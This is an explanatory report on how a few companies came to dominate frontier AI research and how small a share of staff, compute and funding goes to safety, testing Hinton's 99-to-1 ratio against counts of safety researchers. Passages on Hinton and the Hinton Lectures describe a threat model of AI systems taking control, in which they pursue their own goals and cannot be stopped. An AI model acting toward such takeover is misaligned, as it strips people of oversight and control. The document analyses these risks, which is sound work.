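# The concentration of AI research in a few companies and the small share devoted to safety

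## Hinton's claim and the terms needed to test it

AI research divides roughly into work that makes AI systems more capable and work that keeps them from causing harm. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable systems, and their managers decide how to divide staff, money and computing power between the two. Critics have complained since at least 2023 that safety gets very little. That year, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that 99 people were making AI better for every one trying to keep it under control.

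The ratio is hard to test because Hinton has applied it to different quantities in different years, and people who count safety researchers disagree about who qualifies.

### The statement and its author

Hinton gave the ratio in June 2023 at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto, where Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him. Thompson brought up Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and expected the good in AI to outweigh the bad. According to the University of Toronto's account, *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, Hinton doubted that a good AI could hold back a bad one. He wanted developers to study, before AI became smarter than people, how it might try to take control, and thought governments might encourage the big companies to put "comparable resources" into that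 work. He said there were "99 very smart people trying to make [AI] better" and "one very smart person" working on how to stop it taking over, and that "maybe you want to be more balanced".

Hinton had done as much as anyone to make AI better. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. His research on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, underlies today's AI models and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He worked at Google for about ten years, until the spring of 2023.

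Hinton says he left Google because he was 75, could no longer program well and wanted to retire. In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he calls the usual story, that he resigned to tell the truth about the dangers, "a myth". His wish to talk about the risks affected only the exact date. Google had asked him to stay and do safety research, and offered to let him say what he liked. He declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money ends up censoring himself.

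### How the claim has changed

Hinton has kept the 1 per cent figure but changed what it is a percentage of. At Collision he was counting people. He did so again in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he told young researchers to compare how many people work on improving AI with how many work on keeping it from getting out of control, and to ask where they could make the most impact. After the Nobel announcement in October 2024, he talked about computing as well as people. In remarks printed in the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he said that many of the best young researchers should work on safety and that governments should force large companies to supply the computing they need.

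Two months later, Hinton applied the figure to research capacity. This time he told the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, in an interview reported by Asia Business Daily's *'AI Daebu' Hinton*, that AI companies devote about 1 per cent of their research capacity to safety, and he asked for thirty times as much. That is close to the one-third of computing power that he wanted the law to require. He had also asked for one-third in 2023, but as a share of research budgets. He repeated the one-third figure in 2025 for CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. CBS asked the AI companies he had discussed how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number.

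By January 2026, Hinton was describing the split in terms of money. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), he said that "99 per cent of corporate investment goes to making AI models smarter" and 1 per cent goes to safety, leaving philanthropists to fund most of the safety work. The page announces a US$700,000 gift from one such philanthropy, the Good Ventures foundation, to support his advocacy.

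The remedy Hinton proposes has changed more than the ratio he gives. In May 2023, he thought a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" and wanted development to continue with comparable resources going to safety (Fortune, 2023). In the summer of 2025, he still saw no chance of stopping development. In September 2026, OpenAI and SpaceX backed a call from their rival Anthropic to slow down work on the most advanced models. Hinton said this was better than nothing but not good enough, and that government needed independent evaluators to test the models, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Two months later, Channel 4 journalist Kennedy (2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

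The Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety that Hinton hosts, took place in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. Hinton told the audience that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. The lecturer, former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, began with the sentence he considered most important, which was that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, recorded Christiano's definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported much of what the lectures covered about deadlines and control, but no ratio. The following week, Hinton told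 Kennedy that "we're not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to share the planet with a superintelligent AI, repeating his 2023 complaint without the number.

### A count, a comparison and a judgement

Hinton's Collision remark combines claims that need different evidence. One is that few people work on controlling AI. Anyone with a good list of researchers can check that by counting, without knowing anything about the rest of the field.

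The claim that many more people work on capability than on control depends on the size of both groups, and the ratio can worsen even as more people work on control. Suppose 300 people work on control and 30,000 on capability, and some years later the figures are 900 and 180,000. The number working on control has tripled, but the ratio of capability to control researchers has gone from 100 to 1 to 200 to 1. Safety research would be both booming and falling behind. Growth on that scale is plausible. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton told Zhao (2025) that perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on ideas like his 20 or 40 years ago, and that hundreds of thousands do now.

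Counting researchers cannot settle whether the imbalance is dangerous. To think it is, one must also believe that AI might take control, that research could prevent this, and that the present number of researchers will not manage it in time. Hinton's critics mostly dispute these beliefs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that his 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied, in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, that he was pointing to a serious risk and predicting nothing specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Neither man was disputing how researchers are divided between safety and other work, so someone who agrees with Huang can accept the 99 to 1 ratio and think it about right,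 while someone who shares Hinton's fear might find 9 to 1 nearly as bad.

The complaint also assumes that a few companies decide how most of the work on the most advanced AI is divided. At Collision, Hinton spoke of "the big companies" and what government might encourage them to do. A year later, in remarks reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024), he named Microsoft, Google and possibly Amazon, Nvidia and Meta as competitors in a race, and said that if one pulled out the others would keep going. If the assumption is right, the ratio depends mostly on a few budget decisions that rivals make while watching each other, and much less on thousands of individual career choices. A few people could then change the ratio quickly, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had.

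Hinton puts only part of the blame on the small number of companies. When Zhao asked him whether control by a few giants would amount to a technological dictatorship, he pointed to the political system those companies operate in. He said Google had behaved fairly responsibly up to 2023 and had withheld working chatbots from the public, partly because it did not want to interfere with its search business.

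### Too little safety research, or the wrong kind

Attention can also be uneven among the risks themselves, which the ratio does not measure. Hinton listed six risks at Collision: bias and discrimination, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, "battle robots" and the end of humanity. The day before, an editorial in *Nature* had argued that talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hinton replied that the existential risk was real too and that people needed to work on it in advance. BetaKit's *AI risks* reported that Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, who spoke at the same conference, shared Hinton's worry to a lesser degree and wanted more public discussion of immediate and medium-term problems.

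That dispute is about uneven coverage, meaning that some safety problems get far more work than others. Coverage could remain uneven even if half of all AI researchers moved to safety, since they might all choose the same problem, while a tiny safety field could still spread its work evenly. A low safety share and uneven coverage therefore need separate evidence, and hiring more safety researchers makes coverage more even only if they work on the neglected problems.

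### Definitions

*Capabilities research* is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. *Safety research* is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. In the *narrow* sense it covers loss of control and catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon. The *broad* sense adds fairness, reliability, privacy and everyday harms. Of Hinton's six risks, the end of humanity belongs to the narrow sense, while bias and fake news belong only to the broad one. Battle robots could fit either sense, and unemployment is arguably a matter for economists. His "one very smart person" is a safety researcher in the narrow sense, because *Godfather of AI*, the conference organiser's write-up by marie, reports that he wanted empirical work on how AI goes wrong and whether it tries to get control.

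Some work counts as both safety and capabilities research. Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and at OpenAI he led the team that brought it into production systems. Making a model do what people want is a safety aim, but it also improves the product. Christiano and Hinton now call the technique a temporary band-aid. A study that classifies this work as safety will report a larger safety field than one that classifies it as capabilities, even if both counts are accurate.

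A *frontier company* trains AI models that are among the most capable. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, and *research compute* is the part a company spends on research and development rather than on serving customers. The *safety share* is the fraction of a stated total (staff, papers, money or compute) devoted to safety research.

### One company, six safety shares

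The share devoted to safety depends heavily on which total is used. An invented company with 1,000 staff might have 600 technical staff, 250 of whom do research. Of these researchers, 20 work on safety in the narrow sense and another 40 on fairness, reliability and privacy, which makes 60 in the broad sense. The other 190 do capabilities research.

| Share of | Narrow safety (20 people) | Broad safety (60 people) |
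|---|---|---|
| All staff (1,000) | 2% | 6% |
| Technical staff (600) | 3.3% | 10% |
| Research staff (250) | 8% | 24% |

The company's press office and a critic can both truthfully describe the same workforce, the first by saying that almost a quarter of the company's researchers work on safety and the second by saying that 2 per cent of its staff do. The two figures differ by a factor of twelve.

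Hinton compares people who improve AI with people who work on control, so his ratio excludes both the sales team and the fairness researchers. At this company, the ratio is 190 to 20, or 9.5 to 1. The company would have to cut its control researchers from 20 to about two to reach 99 to 1.

Real organisations are harder to measure. Suppose the company also employs 30 people who review reports of abuse and enforce its rules for users. They do safety work but no research, so they count only towards the safety share of all staff, raising that broad figure to 9 per cent. Dividing all 90 safety workers by the 250 researchers would give a meaningless 36 per cent, because 30 of the 90 are not researchers. Part-time safety work also complicates the count. If ten engineers each spend a fifth of their time on safety, counting names gives ten safety workers, while counting full-time equivalents (FTE),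 which adds up working time, gives two.

Changing the unit can change the result even more. The 20 control researchers are 8 per cent of the research staff, but they might get only 1 per cent of the research compute. Their share of spending is even smaller, because so much of the money goes into buildings and chips. Anthropic alone has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure, by Kennedy's account, and any research team's salaries are tiny by comparison. Hinton's 2026 statement about corporate investment could therefore be accurate in a year when his 2023 statement about people was far off.

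He cited no survey for either. He has used the same round figure for people, research capacity and investment over three years in which the industry grew enormously, so it is best taken as a figure of speech for "hardly any". It can still be compared with measurements, because even a rough count can distinguish 1 per cent from 10 or 30 per cent. To test the remark at Collision, the count must compare researchers working on control with researchers working on capability.

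## How a few companies came to lead AI research

In his complaint, Hinton assumes that a few companies decide what most researchers at the frontier work on. That would have been wrong in 2000, when universities and companies still shared AI research fairly evenly, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an article from MIT's business school.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, ended that balance. Larger networks trained with more compute gave better results, and companies could pay for that compute while universities mostly could not. Researchers moved to the companies, the models became products, and income from those products helped pay for the next, larger training run. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the result as a cumulative advantage.

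### Industry's rise up to 2021

In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023), Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson of MIT and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech measured the change. They looked at the inputs to AI research (compute, data and people) and its outputs (papers, models, and results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
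|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The year's ten largest models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, led a benchmark | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

The figure for the ten largest models is the most dramatic but the least surprising, because larger models take more money to build. The benchmark results are better evidence, because a small and clever model could have won. Until 2017, academia led the benchmark for sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text) 77 per cent of the time. Since 2020, companies have been involved in every leading model on it. The share of papers with company authors changed least, and it overstates industry's role, because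 a paper with one company author and nine from universities still counts as a company's.

A few companies came to lead AI research in good part because they had more money to spend on it. US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had spent as much on DeepMind alone in 2019, and industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021.

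Companies outspend universities in other fields too, but in those fields they often divide the work. In drug research, universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost and companies run the expensive trials. Thompson told Eastwood that AI work is harder to divide, because anyone who wants to add something to ChatGPT has to build on the whole model. Basic and applied AI research also overlap. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies were using it in products almost immediately. Whoever can afford the applied work therefore also has a lot of influence over the basic research.

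Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson saw some good in this, because companies had given academics free software tools, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and had given the public better products. They set no target for academia's share, but they wanted universities to keep enough capacity to audit the companies' models and build alternatives in the public interest.

### How each advantage led to the next

The concentration of AI research began with developers making models bigger, because they had found that models improved fairly reliably as they grew. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) reports that the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, which works out to more than fivefold a year.

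A developer can stay out of this race if it finds another way to build a good model. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It has about 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, while xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion. Olmo's developers put their effort into choosing and cleaning the training data, and the report calls its performance comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks. That description is generous, since on a mathematics exam in the report an Olmo 3 model scores 78 per cent and Grok 4 scores 93. Avoiding the race seems easier in specialised science, where a genomics model with 200 million parameters beat one nearly 200 times larger, and where most of the large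 models come from collaborations between sectors.

The growing scale of AI models shut universities out because developers must spend most of the money before they know whether a model is any good. A developer needs chips, buildings, electricity and engineers, and must pay for many failed experiments. Large companies can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting more over the internet. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* puts companies' compute at more than 1,000 times that of universities and concludes that no university in the world can build a frontier system.

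Cheaper chips have not let universities catch up. The cost of a given amount of GPU computation fell by more than 99 per cent between 2006 and 2024, so universities can now afford experiments that were once at the frontier, but the frontier has since moved. Public computing helps more directly. The US government's pilot of a National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. They do useful work on modest machines, but none of them can compete with OpenAI.

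*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives computing power as one simple reason why researchers left universities for companies. Companies hired established academics as well as new graduates. In the *Science* paper's data, the number of AI faculty recruited by industry rose eightfold from 2006. The group at the top is small. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which mapped the people and organisations behind the main language models, traces nearly every significant frontier model back through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from the research group Google Brain. When these people change jobs, they take their knowledge with them, so no company keeps a method to itself for long, but the knowledge mostly goes to another frontier company.

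Industry's lead in hiring new PhDs is the part of the process that has most visibly weakened. In its chapter on education, Stanford HAI reports that industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, and argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. But industry hired slightly more of these graduates in 2024 than in 2022, 288 compared with 280. Its share fell mainly because academia's hires rose from 79 to 145. The survey covers only first jobs, so it would miss a professor who later leaves for a company.

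Data also favoured the companies, because people generate it by using their products. WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Several leading researchers think the largest developers have already used up the good public text, and a shortage of data could in principle slow those developers down. Companies have responded by buying data, which still gives the richest an advantage. Amazon, for example, signed a deal in May 2025 to train on the content of *The New York Times*.

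For years, the money for the next training run came largely from investors. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a year's income at the current rate, then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly reached almost $45 billion by May. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, which its revenue could by then plausibly cover.

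The leading AI companies may not be able to keep increasing their compute at the recent rate for much longer. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), points out that world spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. The leading companies have been able to quadruple their compute every year partly by taking a growing share of the total. Once that share can grow no further, quadrupling would require world spending to more than double every year, which Josh You thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

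OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, and rent most of it from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, some of which compete with them. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI to serve more customers and run more experiments. Part of the income from a successful model therefore goes to the hardware's owners, which can spend it on models of their own.

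### Industry's share in 2025

Industry produced 93 of the 102 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, or 91 per cent. Academia produced two, industry and academia jointly produced five, and other organisations produced two. Much of industry's total came from three companies. OpenAI released 20 of the models, Google 14 and Alibaba 11.

Epoch AI's staff compile the list of notable models by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. The list leaves out the many small models made by students and hobbyists, and it counts minor and major releases equally. Still, only an enormous selection bias could produce a count of 93 to two if the true numbers were close to equal.

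The pattern is nearly the opposite for papers, with academia producing 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5 per cent. Industry's share is lower than the 38 per cent in the *Science* paper, but the difference does not show that industry has retreated. The older figure covers leading conferences and includes any paper with a company co-author, while the newer one covers some 258,000 publications of every kind.

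The 100 most-cited AI publications of each year are a better sign of change. Industry was responsible for 19 of them in 2022 and only six in 2024. (Google still tied with Stanford University for first place among organisations, with seven, because that count includes papers written jointly with other institutions.) Citations take years to accumulate, so the 2024 list may change. But companies were releasing almost all of the notable models during the fall, so they probably still had good ideas and may have stopped publishing many of them.

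### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

A company can lead in AI models without using most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the power capacity of the data centres the company rents. OpenAI disclosed that this was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix that Nvidia, OpenAI's main supplier, was selling at about that time. It knew roughly how much power each type of chip needs, so it could calculate how many of each OpenAI had. To add up the different types, it converted them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same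 peak speed, and got a total of about 1.7 million.

The world total comes from chip sales, which had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these chips were running, because installation takes time. If it took three months, about 16 million would have been in operation, and if it took six, about 12 million. Dividing 1.7 million by those totals gives 11 and 14 per cent.

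Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with an estimate for each of the five companies. The table lists these estimates alongside the number of notable models each company released in 2025.

| Developer | Compute at end of 2025, median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 20 |
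| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 14 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4 (all of Meta) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 5 |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Epoch AI checked the OpenAI figure a second way, dividing the company's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending by the likely rental price of a chip, and got 1.64 million. For Anthropic, it had to rely mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity Anthropic had. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only about 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic could have added capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips, or the memo could be wrong.

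Compute use is even harder to estimate for Google and Meta, because each company shares its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud division, and Epoch AI had to judge how much of each half was DeepMind's. Epoch AI concedes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that this took "significant guesswork" and that DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. It describes its estimate of Meta's split as "vibe-sy".

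The claim of "under half" is probably right, though only narrowly on the less favourable assumption. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of 16 million but 51 per cent of 12 million. The 51 per cent figure is too high, because if chips took six months to install, Google and Meta would also have had fewer in operation than their medians imply. Adjusting for this would bring the share back below half.

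Much of the remaining compute is not used for frontier research. It is used to choose advertisements and videos for social media users, run smaller developers' models, or support work in fields such as robotics and biology. Even OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research in 2025.

The leaders' share of compute is likely to rise. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately naive calculation by You, they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, which gives them 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

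### Who leads depends on what is counted

Counting papers would not identify OpenAI as a leader in AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, found about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, China was home to the five institutions that published the most. The Chinese Academy of Sciences came first, with just under 20,000 of the articles. The Academy's share was less than 2 per cent of the total, so paper production is hardly concentrated. ETO included only articles with an English title or abstract, so a fuller count would probably put the Chinese institutions further ahead.

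The order of countries changes when only the most-cited 10 per cent of these articles are counted. Authors in the United States contributed to 36 per cent of them and authors in China to 31 per cent, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences remained the leading institution.

Companies are more prominent in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies and other industry institutions, but Google and Microsoft each wrote more than any university. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted papers at leading conferences that companies and universities wrote together, and found 612 from Microsoft Research Asia, 544 from Alibaba and 57 from Google.

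Chinese companies, as well as Californian ones, develop frontier models. Alibaba released more notable models in 2025 than Anthropic did, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax released others. Much of these companies' work is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run the trained models. In February 2025, a DeepSeek model briefly matched the best American one. By March 2026, the leading American model led by just 2.7 per cent on the measure that Stanford HAI used.

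These developers have managed this with far less income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. In October 2026, it also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Staying half a year behind evidently costs much less than being first, which weakens the claim that revenue decides everything. Open-weight releases also give university researchers strong models whose internals they can study.

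Most of the leading open-weight developers are also companies, so they add to the number of companies and countries at the frontier without returning the lead to universities. Managers at Alibaba and DeepSeek decide how much safety research to do, just as managers at OpenAI do. These American and Chinese developers all work in an industry that is much more concentrated further up the supply chain, where one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips.

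### What companies keep secret

Outsiders can count AI models because companies want people to use them, but the research behind the models is harder to see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most demanding models, how much data they trained on or how long the training took. Developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. People who download a model can therefore study the finished product without learning how its developers made it.

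Companies used to publish more of this work. Industry-funded papers have fallen as a share of the total since 2020, by 14 per cent according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), even as other researchers have engaged with them more. This fits the drop in industry's most-cited papers, though neither figure measures how much research the companies left unpublished.

Secrecy matters for Hinton's ratio because it probably hides more capabilities research than safety research. A company that publishes a better training method gives its rivals an advantage, but it usually loses less by publishing a way to detect that a model is lying. The invented company has 190 capabilities researchers and 20 control researchers. If each produces one result a year, and the company publishes a tenth of its capabilities results and four-fifths of its control results, outsiders see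 19 capabilities papers and 16 control papers. The published ratio is about 1.2 to 1, while the true ratio is 9.5 to 1.

Outsiders don't know the companies' real publication rates, so they can't correct for them. Researchers outside the companies have to rely on indirect evidence, as Epoch AI did when it used information about electricity and a leaked memo. Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise, which can show what kinds of researcher a company wants to hire but not how many it already has.

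## How many people work on AI safety

Outsiders estimate the number of AI safety workers from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Their worldwide estimates range from about 600 technical researchers to a few thousand workers of all kinds. At the frontier companies alone, one count found 85 people and another, six months later, reportedly found 373.

### A list of organisations

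*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed of these estimates. McAleese used an AI search tool to help him list every organisation he could find that works on AI safety. He then estimated each one's number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) by looking at its team page, LinkedIn presence and research output and making what he calls "an intuitive guess".

He estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, up from 300 and 100 in his first count in 2022. The technical group works on problems such as alignment, interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities, and the non-technical group works on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or something comparably final, and he left out bias and the safety of self-driving cars. His counts are therefore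 close to the narrow sense of safety.

The technical list has about 70 organisations, and more than half have five or fewer full-time-equivalent staff. The largest is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Anthropic has 40, METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do) has 31 and Google DeepMind has 30.

The non-technical list is a much looser collection. It includes 50 people at the European Union's AI Office, 20 at the protest group Pause AI and 15 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Organisations that McAleese labels "research" account for only 161 of the 489 FTEs in his table, although some that he labels "governance" also do research. A better estimate of the number of people doing safety research is therefore the 600 on the technical list plus perhaps a couple of hundred, rather than the combined 1,100.

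### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that the number of technical FTEs had grown by 21 per cent a year. This figure is probably too low, because his model assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. He knew when each one was founded and roughly how big it is now, but not how big it was in between. DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in 2010, the year the company was founded, when it can hardly have had any. The assumption makes the counts for early years too high and leaves new organisations as the only source of growth.

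A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, while the model gives about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. His two headline totals, 300 and 600, imply growth of 26 per cent a year. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, gives a similar growth rate of 25 per cent for researchers who end up working in the field. The two figures are not fully independent, since Kidd also supplied some of McAleese's data.

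The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is more doubtful. In 2022, for example, after a reader objected to his first figure, McAleese estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge had about four people. His 2025 estimate was 25. One of the centre's researchers then told him that this figure covered a broad range of ethics and humanities work, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant. The centre may therefore have grown from four people to about six, not 25. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated in some cases.

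### What the list leaves out

Most of McAleese's critics thought he had missed people. The most important objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who said he had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Plenty of academics study safety problems full-time without calling their work AI safety or belonging to a group that does. The researcher also thought that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety. The technical list has just one group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with ten FTEs.

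McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between new alignment methods and benchmarks and would not appear in his count. He said he might add an "other" category for such people. His 2022 count had one, with about 80 independent and academic researchers he found by searching a specialist forum for authors. They made up roughly a quarter of that year's technical total. Because the newer count has no such category, real growth may have been faster than a comparison of 300 with 600 suggests.

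Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 technical researchers had been working in 2016, and by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese always discovers people some years late, the true number today is probably 50 to 100 per cent above his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from adding organisations and part from the shortcut in his model. The second part weakens the reader's argument, because a change of method is not evidence of undiscovered researchers.

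Two corrections to McAleese's figures give more direct evidence. The critic from Berkeley counted 18 technical FTEs at the centre, where McAleese had ten, and somebody else thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where he had 30. These are only two of about 70 entries, and people are more likely to complain about a figure that is too low for their own group. But the corrections raise the figures by 80 per cent and at least a third, and the missing academics would add to the total. About 1,000 seems a better guess than 600.

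Other errors inflate the count. The original list had two entries for Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, with 10 and 40 FTEs. When a reader asked whether one of them was meant to cover volunteers, McAleese said it was a mistake and replaced both with a single entry of 30. The duplicate had added 20 FTEs, about 3 per cent of the total.

### The case for a few thousand

In *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, raised its estimate from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents, about three-quarters of them technical, with a 90 per cent range of 200 to 1,000. Qureshi (2026), writing for the same charity in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, said that "a few thousand people" were focusing on the most important risks.

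This does not show that the field grew tenfold. Qureshi starts from McAleese's 1,100 and calls it a likely undercount for the reason the Berkeley critic gave. The article also covers risks other than loss of control, including small groups using AI to seize power, and the moral status of AI systems. It doesn't list organisations or break down its total, so readers can't check how much of the increase comes from new people and how much from the wider subject.

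Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives a similar figure for the narrower problem of misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Going by his knowledge of the organisations, he wrote in a reply to a reader that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on it. The charity had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, but had not published them.

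So the higher estimate rests on the judgement of well-connected people at one charity. They have no obvious motive to inflate it, though, because part of their argument for a career in AI safety is that so few people work in the field.

The number of people in training also suggests that the lists are incomplete. Safety research fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but growth of 21 per cent on a base of 604 would add only about 127 people. Either the great majority of these graduates find no job in the field, or many find one at places McAleese did not list. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety, but it is unusually prestigious, so other programmes probably do worse.

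Qureshi argues that AI risk is neglected by comparing the few thousand people working on it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. McAleese, responding to a similar comparison with green energy jobs, instead pointed to the Human Genome Project, which he estimated had about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand focused people can solve a hard technical problem.

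### Counting inside the frontier companies

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted safety staff only at the companies building the most powerful models. She called her count "a rough estimate" and wrote that the people making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, gives her figures as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. These figures need some caution because they are second-hand and, according to Mentat, the column does not disclose how she counted or what she counted as safety.

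McAleese's list has 85 full-time-equivalent technical staff at three of these companies and does not include xAI. Mentat also reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 for DeepMind and Anthropic together.

| Company | McAleese, September 2025 (technical FTEs) | Olson, March 2026 (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 170 with Anthropic |
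| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 with DeepMind |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
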